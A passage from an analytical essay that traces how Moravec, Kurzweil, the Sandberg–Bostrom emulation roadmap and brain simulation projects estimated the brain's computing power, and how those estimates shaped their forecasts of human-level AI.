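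McCarthy's best argument was that a slow computer can run the same program as a fast one if someone is willing to wait. Moravec had written that researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems and lacked only the machines to run them. McCarthy called this "simply false". Using Moravec's own numbers, he calculated that a thousand operations on a million-point picture, at 160 seconds each, would take 160,000 seconds, or not quite two days, and about nine hours on a newer model of the PDP-10. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so if a brute-force method existed, he should have been able to demonstrate it on one picture.

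Moravec's account of his own work suggests that researchers need fast machines mainly to find the right program, which might then run on a slower one. In the 1978 version of the essay, he explained that he could judge a change to his program only after it had processed tens of pictures, which took hours, and that many promising ideas would have stretched this to days or weeks. This is a reasonable defence, but it weakens the link between the brain's computing power and the date of AI, because we can't tell from the brain how many failed programs researchers must try first.

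The argument continued in 1998, when the economist Robin Hanson noted in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* that Moravec's examples of progress keeping pace with hardware, such as chess and speech recognition, came from fields that many AI researchers had avoided because they expected computing power to be the obstacle. Those researchers had instead chosen problems where they thought programs lacked knowledge. Moravec admitted that if a few researchers suddenly received 10¹⁴ operations per second, other obstacles would become prominent, but he still thought that computing power determined the pace of progress at the time.

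Moravec can't have chosen his first estimate to explain why machines that had reached some earlier target still could not think. The estimate was a million times the power of the computers his colleagues used, and he published it when his most eminent critic believed that those computers might already be enough.

### The same retina, scaled up twice

By the mid-1980s Moravec had given up hope of a crash programme and was writing *Mind Children* (1988). He replaced the count of switching neurons with an estimate scaled up from the retina. *The Universal Robot* gives the result as ten trillion (10¹³) arithmetic operations per second, or ten thousand Cray 2 supercomputers, and cites *Mind Children* for it.

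His statement shows that both collections of estimates are wrong to list 10¹⁴ for the book. The mistake may come from a dropped unit. In *Building a brain, revisited*, a post to an internet discussion group, Nagle (1990) cited pages 64 and 65 of *Mind Children* for a figure of 10¹⁴ *bits* per second. He then allowed 64 bits for each floating-point operation, which gives about 1.6 × 10¹² FLOP/s for the brain. Someone who copied the 10¹⁴ without its unit would have recorded a figure ten times too high. Someone may also have confused Moravec's works, since one of Carlsmith's endnotes credits the 1988 book with a sentence about the brain's volume that appears in a 1998 paper.

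Moravec's estimate of the computation needed to match the retina hardly changed between 1976 and 1998. In 1976 a PDP-10 took 160 seconds to apply one operation to a million points, which is roughly 160 instructions per point. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) allowed 100 instructions per point and a billion per second for the whole retina, the same total as in 1988. The rise from 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ therefore comes entirely from the factor used to scale from the retina to the brain, which went from 10,000 to 100,000.

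Moravec explained in 2004 that he had scaled by the number of neurons in *Mind Children* and switched to volume in *Robot* because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. His numbers don't quite fit this account. The 1998 paper gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of 1,000, so a strict neuron count would have put the brain at 10¹². The factor of 10,000 used in *Mind Children* looks like a compromise, since it is midway on a logarithmic scale between that ratio and the volume ratio of 100,000.

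He also knew about the difference in size when he wrote *Mind Children*, at least ten years before he gave it as the reason for the increase. Carlsmith quotes page 59 of the book, where Moravec describes the retina's neurons as "smaller and more tightly packed than average".

Volume scaling also depends on the size of the retina, which Moravec described as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. Carlsmith reports that Sarpeshkar, whose own estimates are among the 26, put its area at 25 square centimetres and its thickness at 0.16 millimetres, which gives a volume of 0.4 cubic centimetres. A brain of 1,500 cubic centimetres is then less than 4,000 times as large as the retina, and scaling by volume gives about 4 × 10¹² operations per second, lower than the 1988 estimate. Switching to volume raised Moravec's figure only because he took the retina to be much smaller than Sarpeshkar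 did.

Moravec offered two checks on the new figure. One was a comparison with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and ordinary chess programs needed about 16,000 instructions for each position, so its special chips did the work of a computer running at about 3 × 10¹² instructions per second. This was a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, and concluded that the match supported the estimate. But he had no independent measurement of that fraction. Under the 1988 estimate, the fraction would have been about a third, which might also have seemed plausible for the best player in history.

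The other check used memory. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes. Computers have usually had about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS of speed, which implies 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second, for the brain. Moravec suggested that this ratio reflects how quickly people want computers to respond, so it is weak evidence about how fast a brain computes.

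### Sandberg's objection

Before the 1998 paper appeared in its final form, Anders Sandberg, who later wrote the emulation roadmap with Bostrom, objected in the peer commentary that the retina is a poor sample of the brain. He argued that it is highly optimised for one task, has the same simple structure throughout and has to be flat, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that might do more computing. He thought differences in tissue ruled out any comparison by volume and preferred to count neurons.

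Sandberg put the ratio of neurons at between 1,000 and 10,000, and concluded that Moravec's estimate "may be one or two orders of magnitude too small". But multiplying the retina's 10⁹ by that ratio gives 10¹² to 10¹³, so on his assumptions the estimate was one or two orders of magnitude too large. He also argued separately for a higher figure. He assumed that the cortex has about 10⁸ columns of roughly 100 neurons each, that every column connects to 1% of the others, and that each of the resulting 10¹⁴ links carries 100 spikes a second. At one instruction per spike, that comes to 10¹⁶ instructions per second.

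Moravec replied that volume was a far better guide to computing power than the number of neurons. Two small neurons need about as much material and energy as one neuron of twice the size, so evolution should maximize computation per unit of volume, however many cells that takes. A single neuron with 10,000 synapses might do the work of 50 neurons with 50 synapses each.

This explains why one shouldn't treat all neurons as equal, but, as Moravec conceded, it doesn't show that a cubic millimetre of retina computes as much as a cubic millimetre of cortex. Because vision is so important and the retina must be thin and transparent, it may have evolved to do more computation in a given volume than most brain tissue does, which would make his estimate too high. But the rest of the brain, which need not be transparent, may have evolved better designs, which would make his estimate too low.

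Another commentator, Paul Hughes, gave a different reason for a higher figure. He argued that Moravec would have to raise his at least a hundredfold if microtubules, the protein tubes on which Hameroff based his estimate, played a vital part in the brain's computation. Moravec answered that his method started from what the whole retina does, so it already covered every mechanism inside the retina's cells, unless the retina was producing results that nobody had suspected. This reply works well for the retina but is weaker for the rest of the brain, where cells might use mechanisms that the retina does not.

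### What later models of the retina cost

Moravec never revised his estimate of a billion operations per second for the retina, but newer models of the retina take far more computation to run. Carlsmith examined two that predict the activity of ganglion cells, the million or so cells whose fibres form the optic nerve. Both are artificial neural networks, programs made of many simple units whose connections are adjusted until the output fits recorded data.

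Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) trained a three-layer network on recordings of salamander retinas responding to natural scenes. Its predictions correlated with the recorded responses at more than 0.7, compared with about 0.8 for the retina's own reliability from one showing to the next. The network takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP to predict one second of one cell's activity. Most of that computation is shared across cells, so predicting 2,500 cells takes only slightly more in total, or about 10⁷ FLOP/s per cell. Carlsmith gets 10¹³ FLOP/s for a million ganglion cells. If he had instead divided the computation among the 5 to 15 cells of a typical experiment, he would have got around 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

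Batty and colleagues (2017) used a different kind of network on primate cells and captured about 80% of the explainable variation. Their network needs roughly 10⁵ FLOP per 0.83-millisecond step, or about 10⁸ FLOP/s. Carlsmith was unsure how many cells one network could simulate and assumed one cell per network, which gives 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the whole retina.

| Basis for the retina's cost | Per ganglion cell | Whole retina | Whole brain, at 100,000 times the retina |
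|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec's robot vision programs | 10³ | 10⁹ | 10¹⁴ |
| Maheswaranathan and colleagues | 10⁷ | 10¹³ | 10¹⁸ |
| Batty and colleagues | 10⁸ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁹ |

On one chart, these results would show the retina method's estimate rising by four or five orders of magnitude in twenty years, but the networks perform a different task from the one Moravec considered. He asked how much computing power a robot would need to find edges and movement in a picture ten times a second. The networks predict when individual cells will fire, including details of timing that a robot may not need. The network built by Batty and colleagues updates its prediction about 1,200 times a second, or about 120 times for each of Moravec's pictures. Moravec made a similar distinction. His estimate for the brain allows 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which he thought was probably too few to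 simulate one. He meant it for efficient programs that reproduce the combined work of about a thousand neurons.

The researchers who built these networks also wanted accuracy and had little reason to make them small. Carlsmith notes that some object-recognition programs take in pictures of 224 by 224 points, about twenty times as many points as the salamander network receives, and need only about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to process ten pictures a second. These programs must detect edges, and they also sort pictures into a thousand categories, which the retina can't do.

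Moravec's estimate of a billion is probably too low for everything the retina does, because he counted only edges and movement. Carlsmith would be somewhat surprised if the other functions multiplied the computation needed by 10,000 or more, and he takes the networks as weak evidence for a higher figure. The networks could also understate the computation needed, since researchers have tested them only on a narrow range of scenes and don't know whether the remaining errors matter.

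### Slipping dates and approaching machines

Moravec's recollections and his papers of 1976 and 1998 show how his forecasts changed along with his estimates.

| Forecast made | Brain estimate | Machine he had in mind | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | a million linked chips, for a few billion dollars | about 1984 |
| 1976 | a million PDP-10s | $1 million worth of processors | about 1986 |
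| Late 1970s | 10¹² | a supercomputer, given the effort of a weapons laboratory | about 2000 |
| 1988 | 10¹³ | a $10,000 computer | 2020 to 2030 |
| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | a $1,000 computer | 2020s |

By the time he published the figure of 10¹³, the first two dates had passed. The higher estimate explains little of the delay, so there is little reason to think he raised it as an excuse. His main error was about prices. In 1976 he believed that $1,000 already bought a machine only somewhat weaker than a PDP-10, and that the price would fall a thousandfold in ten years, to about a dollar. In the 1998 paper he gave the price of similar power as about $10,000 in the mid-1980s and $1,000 in 1990. His price for 1986 was too low by a factor of about 10,000, while his brain estimate had risen by a factor of ten at most. He had also stopped expecting anyone to pay for a large machine and was waiting for a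 cheap one.

Moravec's forecast date stayed roughly the same between 1988 and 1998, even though he raised his estimate of the brain's computing power tenfold and cut the price of the computer in the forecast to a tenth. The date held because new data had shown that the cost of computing was falling faster than he had thought. Moravec believed that computers were then doubling in power every year, and at that rate a tenfold increase in the brain estimate delays the forecast by a little over three years. So even if he raised the estimate to offset the faster progress in hardware, as a suspicious reader could say, the effect would have been small.

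Moravec replaced each of his first two estimates before computers reached it. The fastest computer ran at about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s when he dropped 10¹², and at 1.3 × 10¹² when he dropped 10¹³, which supercomputers did not pass until 2002. There is still reason to suspect that faster computers prompted the second change. By then the old estimate was only about 8 times the speed of the fastest computer, and the new one was about 70 times that speed. Moravec also recalled that he updated the calculation in light of "the actual progress" of robots in the 1990s. His stated reason, the size of neurons, had nothing to do with hardware, but he could have acted on it in 1988.

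The rest of his record suggests he wasn't moving the goalposts. His three estimates were about 6,000, 1,000 and 70 times the speed of the fastest computer at the time, so computers were catching up even though he kept raising his estimates. In the 1998 paper he predicted that supercomputers would be more than powerful enough to match a human mind within a decade, so he could be proved wrong about the role of hardware. He also declined Sandberg's and Hughes's invitations to raise his estimate.

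Moravec did not raise the estimate again. In *Ripples and Puddles* (2000), he still gave a figure on the order of 100 trillion calculations per second. In 2008, when the fastest computer was about ten times faster than his estimate for the brain, he was still getting the same figure by multiplying a billion calculations for the retina by 100,000, as Carlsmith's endnotes record.

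## Ray Kurzweil's figures, 1999 to 2024

Kurzweil's estimate fell while Moravec's rose. He put the brain at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), used 10¹⁶ in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), and has favoured 10¹⁴ since *How to Create a Mind* (2012). Throughout those years he forecast that machines would match human intelligence by 2029.

### A synapse count older than the book

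The 1999 figure dates from at least seven years earlier. Kurzweil (1992), in *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, a magazine column, had already multiplied the same three numbers:

10¹¹ neurons × 1,000 connections × 200 calculations per second = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second

This is the usual mechanistic formula, with one operation per spike and an assumed firing rate of 200 times a second for every neuron, which is far above the real average.

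In the column he compared his figure for the brain with the Ricoh RN100, a computer built to simulate neurons directly in hardware. It handled 128 million connections a second, about 150 million times too few. He expected the number of computing elements on a chip and the speed of each to double every 18 months. Chips would therefore quadruple in power over that time and grow a thousandfold in seven and a half years, and a personal neural computer would match the brain in about 2012. In 2012 he put a routine desktop computer at 10¹⁰ calculations per second, two million times too slow to match the brain, although specialised chips could do much better.

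He had given up the 2012 date long before then. By 2000 he expected $1,000 to buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second in about 2020, and he also put that point about twenty years away in a talk that Edge published as *The Singularity*. He had moved the date back eight years without changing his estimate for the brain, so his mistake, like Moravec's, was in his forecast for computers.

### Four figures in one book

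In *The Singularity Is Near* Kurzweil switched from counting synapses to scaling up programs. One of these estimates was Moravec's 10¹⁴ calculations per second, based on the retina. Another started from software by the researcher Lloyd Watts that locates sounds the way the human auditory system does. Watts thought that matching human performance would take 10¹¹ calculations per second. The brain regions that do this hold at least 0.1% of the brain's neurons, so Kurzweil multiplied by 1,000 and also got 10¹⁴. The highest of these estimates came from a simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum, which helps control movement. The simulation needed 10⁸ calculations per second, or 10,000 per neuron, which comes to 10¹⁵ for the brain's 10¹¹ neurons.

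Kurzweil then adopted 10¹⁶, ten to a hundred times more than these results. He added this margin of safety because researchers had only begun to work out how the brain operates. He estimated 10¹⁹, a thousand times more, for copying a particular person's personality, because that might require simulating what happens inside each neuron, including its dendrites.

In 2005 Kurzweil assumed that the amount of computation a dollar buys doubled every year. At that rate, the lowest and highest of his four figures give hardware dates about 17 years apart.

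| Figure | What it was for | Fastest computer passed it | $1,000 buys it, if $1,000 buys 10¹⁶ in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | matching the brain's function, lower estimates | June 2005 | 2013 |
| 10¹⁵ | matching the brain's function, higher estimate | June 2008 | 2017 |
| 10¹⁶ | the same, with a margin of safety | November 2011 | 2020 |
| 10¹⁹ | copying a personality | not by November 2026 | 2030 |

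In interviews Kurzweil usually gave only the figure of 10¹⁶ calculations per second. In Forbes' *Long Live AI* (2005) he said "we need about 10 quadrillion calculations a second" and expected that much computing power to cost $1,000 by around 2020. He told Computerworld that the same number was "sufficient" and that two planned Japanese supercomputers would reach it by 2010. "Sufficient" is a weaker claim than "need", because it allows that less might be enough. The Forbes interview did not mention that his own calculations had come out lower.

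### The pattern recognizers of 2012

*How to Create a Mind* sets out a theory of the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. An extract, *How to Make a Mind* (Kurzweil, 2013), starts from the observation that mammals think in hierarchies. They recognise an arrangement of elements as a pattern, give it a symbol, and use that symbol as an element in a larger pattern. Kurzweil proposed that the neocortex does this with about 300 million small circuits, which he called pattern recognizers. In his theory, some detect the crossbar of a capital A, and others, much higher in the hierarchy, detect irony or humour.

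To get a brain compute estimate, he supposed that imitating one recognizer for one cycle takes about 3,000 calculations and that the brain runs through about 100 cycles a second:

3 × 10⁸ recognizers × 3,000 calculations × 100 cycles per second = 9 × 10¹³ calculations per second

Kurzweil rounded this to 10¹⁴. In *About The Author*, on the book's website, he denied that this was a reduction. He wrote that he had also derived about 10¹⁴ in 2005, and had used a range of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ "to be conservative". That is a fair description of the calculations in the earlier book, except the one based on the cerebellum. But he had used 10¹⁶ for his dates and given that figure to journalists, and he dropped it after 2012.

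One weakness of the new derivation is that its least certain factor, the 3,000 calculations, depends on how closely the brain resembles the programs Kurzweil knew best. In answers written around 2012 and reproduced in *A conversation on creating a mind* (2022), Kurzweil says that the mathematics of the neocortex is very similar to hierarchical hidden Markov models, a statistical method he had helped to pioneer. If he was wrong about the resemblance, 30,000 calculations per cycle would be as easy to defend as 3,000, and would raise the estimate to 10¹⁵.

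The derivation also covers only the neocortex. Kurzweil's reason was that people think with the neocortex, which he put at 80% of the brain's mass. But the cerebellum has more neurons, and his highest functional estimate in 2005 was based on it. Leaving it out removed his only calculation that had come out above 10¹⁴. *Will our children become cyborgs?* (polymath07, 2024), a blog review of Kurzweil's latest book, argues that it makes little sense to model the rest of the brain before anyone fully understands the cerebellum, which connects thought to the body and the senses.

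### The figure in the 2024 book

Kurzweil kept the lower figure in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). polymath07 gives his current estimate as 10¹⁴, compared with 10¹⁶ in 2005. Live Forever Club quotes a passage from the book in which Kurzweil recalls a 1993 debate with his mentor Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI. In the debate, Kurzweil argued that about 10¹⁴ calculations per second were needed "to begin to emulate human intelligence".

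This is hard to reconcile with his November 1992 column, which gave a figure 200 times higher. He may have had a lower threshold in mind for the debate, since beginning to emulate intelligence is less than matching it. He may also have misremembered. The column mentions 100 trillion (10¹⁴) simultaneous computations, which he then multiplies by 200. In the passage he presents 10¹⁴ as a view he had held for thirty years, so he gives no reason there for lowering the estimate. The reason he gave in 2012 was that his model of the neocortex and recent neuroscience led him back to 10¹⁴.

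Kurzweil was even less consistent in speech. In his TED talk *The Last 6 Decades of AI* (Kurzweil, 2024), he said that in 1999 he had "figured we'd need about a trillion calculations per second" for human-level AI and had therefore estimated 2029. He gave nearly the same account in Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024). A trillion is 10¹², which is 20,000 times lower than the figure in his 1999 book. He was discussing a chart of calculations per second *per dollar*, so he may have meant a trillion for each dollar, or 10¹⁵ for $1,000, which is still only a twentieth of the 1999 figure.

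### How far the cut moved the dates

Dividing the brain estimate by 100 means computers need 6.6 fewer doublings of computing power to reach it. At the yearly doubling Kurzweil assumed in 2005, the date when a $1,000 machine matches the brain moves from 2020 to 2013. In *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil puts the doubling time at about sixteen months, and at that rate the lower estimate makes the date almost nine years earlier. polymath07 read a doubling time of 18.4 months off the book's main chart, which makes the difference ten years.

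His forecast for human-level AI did not move at all.

| Year | Brain estimate | When he expected cheap hardware to match it | Human-level AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 2012 | no date in the column |
| 1999 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | about 2020 | 2029 |
| 2005 | 10¹⁶ | about 2020 | 2029 |
| 2012 | 10¹⁴ | "well before the end of this decade" | 2029 |
| 2024 | 10¹⁴ | already matched, on his chart | 2029 |

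A few months after he published the lower estimate, Kurzweil told Fortune, "On that question I've consistently said 2029" (O'Keefe 2013, *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?*). By 2024 he thought human-level AI would probably come sooner, but he saw no reason to change the prediction.

Kurzweil's fixed date of 2029 is reasonable if software, not hardware, determines when human-level AI arrives. That was his position in 2005, when he expected affordable hardware by 2020 but accurate simulations of every brain region only by the late 2020s. As Carlsmith points out, he gave a whole chapter of the book to software. Bringing the hardware date forward from 2020 to 2013 would then leave 2029 unchanged. But this explanation doesn't fit what Kurzweil said in 2024, that he had found the date by following the price of computing until the required speed became affordable. If so, a lower requirement should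 have produced an earlier date.

Kurzweil's other famous date, 2045, depends more directly on the brain estimate. That is when he expects the Singularity, in which people merge with AI and multiply their intelligence. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the argument from the 2005 book. Ten billion brains, each performing 10¹⁶ calculations per second, give a human total of 10²⁶. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy that much computing power, and a year's spending of $10¹² on computers would buy 10³⁵ calculations per second, a billion times the human total. Kurzweil chose that ratio as the point of profound change.

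With 10¹⁴ per brain, the human total falls to 10²⁴, and computers reach a billion times that total sooner. In the book, $1,000 buys 10¹⁷ in the early 2030s and 10²⁶ in the mid-2040s, so the amount it buys grows a hundredfold about every three years. The lower figure should therefore have moved the Singularity to about 2042. Three years is a small change in a forecast made forty years ahead, and AI Impacts remarks that it is unclear why a billion was the right ratio, but Kurzweil still kept 2045 after dropping one of the numbers he had used to calculate it.

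### Better evidence or a protected date

Kurzweil attributes his lower estimate to better evidence. A margin of safety ought to shrink as people learn more, and by 2012 researchers had seven more years of brain scans and models to work with. The timing also suggests that he was not making excuses for machines. The fastest supercomputer had just reached his old figure of 10¹⁶, and someone who wanted to explain why it could not think would have raised the estimate. Kurzweil cut it to a hundredth of that machine's speed. By the new figure, supercomputers had been fast enough since 2005, so the whole delay had to be due to software.

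A less charitable explanation is that he lowered the estimate because cheap computers were falling behind schedule. If a desktop ran at 10¹⁰ calculations per second in 2012 and doubled in speed every year, it would reach 10¹⁴ in 2025 but 10¹⁶ only in 2032, too late for his forecast. The price data in his 2024 book show a similar gap. On Science Friday he put the latest machine on his chart, from 2023, at 135 billion calculations per second per dollar, or 1.35 × 10¹⁴ for $1,000. If that figure doubled every sixteen months, it would reach 10¹⁶ in about 2031. Only the lower estimate, then, puts a brain's worth of hardware for $1,000 safely before 2029. Changing that date would also have been awkward because he had a public bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a computer from a person by typed conversation.

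However, Kurzweil had little need to protect his 2029 forecast. It didn't require the first human-level AI to run on a $1,000 machine, and at the 2023 price, 10¹⁶ calculations per second cost about $74,000, which many companies could afford. He also may not have noticed any shortfall in 2012, because he didn't expect a constant rate of doubling. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* argues that the rate of progress itself doubles every decade, and for desktops to go from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁴ calculations per second well before 2020, as Kurzweil hoped, their speed had to double about every seven months.

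Several kinds of evidence could distinguish the two explanations. If new findings drove the change, there should be a working model of some part of the neocortex, published between 2005 and 2012, whose measured computing requirement scales up to about 10¹⁴ calculations per second. The 3,000 calculations per cycle don't qualify, because they are Kurzweil's own supposition. Drafts or letters would help his case if they showed that he settled on the number before comparing it with hardware prices, and hurt it if they showed that he first worked out when $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶. It would also help to know whether he would still have cut the estimate if computers had become cheaper faster than he expected. Someone following the evidence would have cut it and brought the dates forward, while someone protecting a predicted date could have kept the margin of safety.

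Dettmers (2015), whose own estimate was 10²¹, complained that Kurzweil had based his predictions on the neuroscience of 2005 and "never updated them", despite discoveries that dendrites process information. That is incorrect, since Kurzweil had published a new derivation three years earlier. But Kurzweil did treat new research unevenly. He took it as a reason to drop a margin of safety, and counted the extra computation inside neurons only towards the separate problem of copying a person. Dettmers's argument is also fairly weak. He reasoned that knowledge of the brain doubles every year, so that people in 2005 had about 0.1% of what they knew in 2015, but more knowledge could just as well have lowered the estimate.

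The evidence best fits a modest version of the first explanation. Kurzweil had functional estimates of around 10¹⁴ from the start, and in 2012 he stopped adding a margin to them. No new measurement required the change, which happened to suit his predicted dates. Lowering an estimate can protect a forecast just as well as the increases critics suspect, because it makes the deadline easier to meet, and a test that looks only for increases will miss it.

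Because Kurzweil has several figures, he can switch to a lower or higher one without announcing a revision. According to polymath07, he says in the 2024 book that if 10¹⁴ is too low, there will "soon" be enough computing power to simulate the proteins in every neuron. If computing power doubles every sixteen months, each factor of ten takes more than four years, so even the 10¹⁹ he once allowed for copying a personality would come 22 years after 10¹⁴.

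Measured against a fixed estimate of the brain's computing power, Kurzweil's hardware forecast is running roughly a decade late. In 2005 he expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second by about 2020, but his later price data point to about 2031. His 2005 assumptions also implied that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁴ in about 2013, but his chart shows this by 2023. The forecast looks nearly on time only if one combines the 2020 date, which he gave for 10¹⁶, with his 2012 estimate of 10¹⁴. In the introduction to his 2024 book, Kurzweil writes that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity".

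## Brain simulation projects and the shift to finer detail

Kurzweil estimated that copying a person's personality would take 10¹⁹ calculations per second, and he kept this figure separate from his lower estimates for matching what the brain does. Many of the highest widely cited figures are also estimates for copying. They come from researchers who build computer models of brain tissue and from the roadmap Sandberg and Bostrom wrote for the Future of Humanity Institute in 2008.

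### How each level of detail gets its number

For each level of detail, Sandberg and Bostrom multiplied the number of items a model must track by the number of operations needed to update each one and by the number of updates per second.

| What the model tracks | Items | Operations per update | Updates per second | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹³ connections | 1 | 100 | 10¹⁵ |
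| Spikes of single neurons | 10¹⁵ connections | 10 | 1,000 | 10¹⁸ |
| Currents and voltages within neurons (electrophysiology) | 10¹⁵ compartments with 10 variables each | 1,000 per compartment | 10,000 | 10²² |
| Concentrations of chemicals (metabolism) | 10¹⁸ concentrations | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10²⁵ |
| Single molecules | 10²⁵ molecules | 1,000 | 10¹⁵ | 10⁴³ |

The coarsest of these models divides the brain's neurons into 10⁸ groups of about a thousand and simulates each group's average activity. The spiking model simulates each neuron separately, which gives it a hundred times as many connections. It also has to update them every millisecond instead of every 10 milliseconds to record when each spike occurs.

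The electrophysiological model divides each neuron into about 10,000 compartments, short stretches of the cell that each have their own voltage. Each compartment has ten variables for things like ion concentrations and the state of the channels that let ions through. The metabolic model has ten times as many compartments and tracks a hundred chemicals in each. The next three levels add proteins in increasing detail, and their estimates are 10²⁶, 10²⁷ and 10³⁰. The last model tracks every molecule, in time steps of a millionth of a billionth of a second.

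Of the 28 orders of magnitude between the top and bottom rows, 13 come from shorter time steps, 12 from the larger number of items and 3 from extra operations per update.

Carlsmith points out in an endnote that the factors for the spiking model, 10¹⁵ × 10 × 1,000, multiply to 10¹⁹, not the stated 10¹⁸. Correcting this error will look like a tenfold increase in the estimate.

The electrophysiology figure is uncertain for a similar reason. Sandberg and Bostrom say each compartment takes 1,000 operations per millisecond, which would make the total 10²¹ operations per second, but they multiply by 10,000 steps a second and get 10²². Their appendix also has an unattributed estimate of 1.2 × 10¹⁸ for this kind of model, based on 10¹¹ neurons with 10,000 compartments each and 1,200 operations per compartment. If the 1,200 operations cover one millisecond, as in the main table, the total for a second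 should be a thousand times higher. The roadmap's figures for electrophysiology therefore differ by a factor of nearly 10,000. Sandberg and Bostrom warned that their numbers were rough and "quite debatable".

The spiking figure is also high because it counts operations for every synapse at every time step. Elsewhere in the roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom give a formula that counts regular updates for each neuron but counts operations for synapses only when spikes arrive. For 10¹¹ neurons with 10,000 synapses each, one spike a second and steps of a tenth of a millisecond, the formula gives 10¹⁵ neuron updates and 10¹⁵ spike arrivals a second. At ten operations for each, the total is 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, 1/500 of the corrected figure of 10¹⁹ for the same kind of model.

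The level of detail a brain emulation needs depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. A computer performs the same logical operations despite small variations in the currents in its wires, so a program can imitate it without modelling the currents. In a turbulent fluid, small eddies affect large ones, and a model that ignores the small eddies soon becomes inaccurate. A spiking model is detailed enough if the brain is like the computer at the level of spikes, but nobody can emulate the brain if it is like the fluid at every level. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed that some level of detail would be enough, but they did not know which.

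### A poll at a workshop on emulation

The roadmap relied partly on the opinions of people at a workshop to find a plausible level of detail. The institute held the workshop in Oxford in May 2007 and invited experts in computational neuroscience, brain scanning, computing, nanotechnology and neurobiology, according to the Alignment Forum's page on the roadmap. In an informal poll, most attendees seemed to agree that emulation would need a level of detail between the spiking model and the metabolic one. Two were more optimistic about coarser models. Two others thought that early emulations might need to track the states or positions of protein complexes, although mature ones could mostly make do with spikes or electrophysiology.

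AI Impacts turned this answer into three figures, 10¹⁸, 10²² and 10²⁵ FLOP/s. The highest is ten million times the lowest, so even if the consensus was right, it barely narrows down how much computing power an emulation needs. On the roadmap's more optimistic price trend, $1 million would buy enough computing power for the spiking model in 2019 but not for the metabolic model until 2044. On its more cautious trend, the dates are 2042 and 2087.

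Carlsmith suspects strong selection effects in who attended the workshop on emulation. It isn't obvious whether these effects would raise or lower the estimate. Attendees may be unusually hopeful that a simple model will be enough, because otherwise emulation looks remote. But people who expect to match the brain's abilities with a program that works quite differently have little reason to attend, and they would probably have given a much lower figure.

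The workshop participants were also judging how much detail it would take to copy a brain. John Fiala, who proposed the list of levels, thought an emulation would need to model at least spikes to capture what is specific to an individual brain. To capture everything that ion channels and chemical signals contribute to computation, he thought it would probably need to model metabolism or something finer. An AI system that only has to perform the brain's tasks does not have to meet either standard.

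Sandberg and Bostrom gave another reason why the first emulation might need more detail than later ones. Its builders would not yet know which details they could leave out. If this is right, estimates of the computing power needed for emulation should fall once someone has a working emulation to experiment on.

The poll also influenced later forecasts. A 2014 model from the Future of Humanity Institute picks the required level of detail at random for each run, with an average around detailed electrophysiology "based on the WBE workshop consensus" (WBE stands for whole brain emulation). It then calculates the computing power needed for that level. Running such a model thousands of times produces a smooth distribution of dates, but the distribution is only as reliable as the opinions of the participants in the Oxford workshop.

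### Simulations by Izhikevich, IBM and Blue Brain

Researchers could simulate as many neurons as there are in a human brain long before they had a computer that anyone considered comparable to the brain. In 2005 the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a model with 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁵ synapses on a cluster of only 27 processors. Simulating one second took 50 days. Storing the synapses would have taken 10,000 terabytes of memory, so his program regenerated the connections whenever it needed them.

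Izhikevich estimated that running the model in real time would take a million processors at 384 gigahertz, or about 4 × 10¹⁷ clock cycles a second. This is roughly his cluster's total clock speed multiplied by the simulation's roughly four-million-fold slowdown. The estimate therefore applies to his particular program, and a better one might have needed far less.

Estimates scaled up from a simulation can be far too low if they ignore how much slower than real time it ran. In 2006 a group led by Mikael Djurfeldt simulated 22 million neurons and 11 billion synapses on a Blue Gene supercomputer at IBM. The part of the machine they used had a nominal speed of 1.15 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, or about 500,000 FLOP/s per neuron, the figure quoted in the roadmap. Multiplying that by 10¹¹ neurons gives about 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the brain. But the computer took 5,942 seconds to simulate one second, so running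 the same model in real time at the scale of the brain would need about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

IBM researchers gave two very different figures in 2009. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues estimated that simulating a human brain in real time would take more than 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The journalist Larry Greenemeier reported that Dharmendra Modha, a co-author of that paper, put a computer comparable to the brain at 4 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. Carlsmith, who cites both, was not sure how Modha got his figure. Modha may have meant a machine that could do what the brain does without simulating it, in which case the two figures don't conflict. But IBM's estimate would look at least 25 times higher on a chart that included only the first figure than on one that included only the second.

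Henry Markram's figures differ far more. He founded the Blue Brain Project, which set out to model mammalian brains in biological detail. Its early work modeled a cortical column, a small cylinder of cortex, with 10,000 realistically shaped neurons and 10⁸ synapses, on a Blue Gene with 8,000 processors. In 2012 the science writer Mitchell Waldrop reported that Markram's full model of the brain would need about 10¹⁸ operations per second. In a 2018 video, Markram gave about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP/s for a real-time *molecular* simulation.

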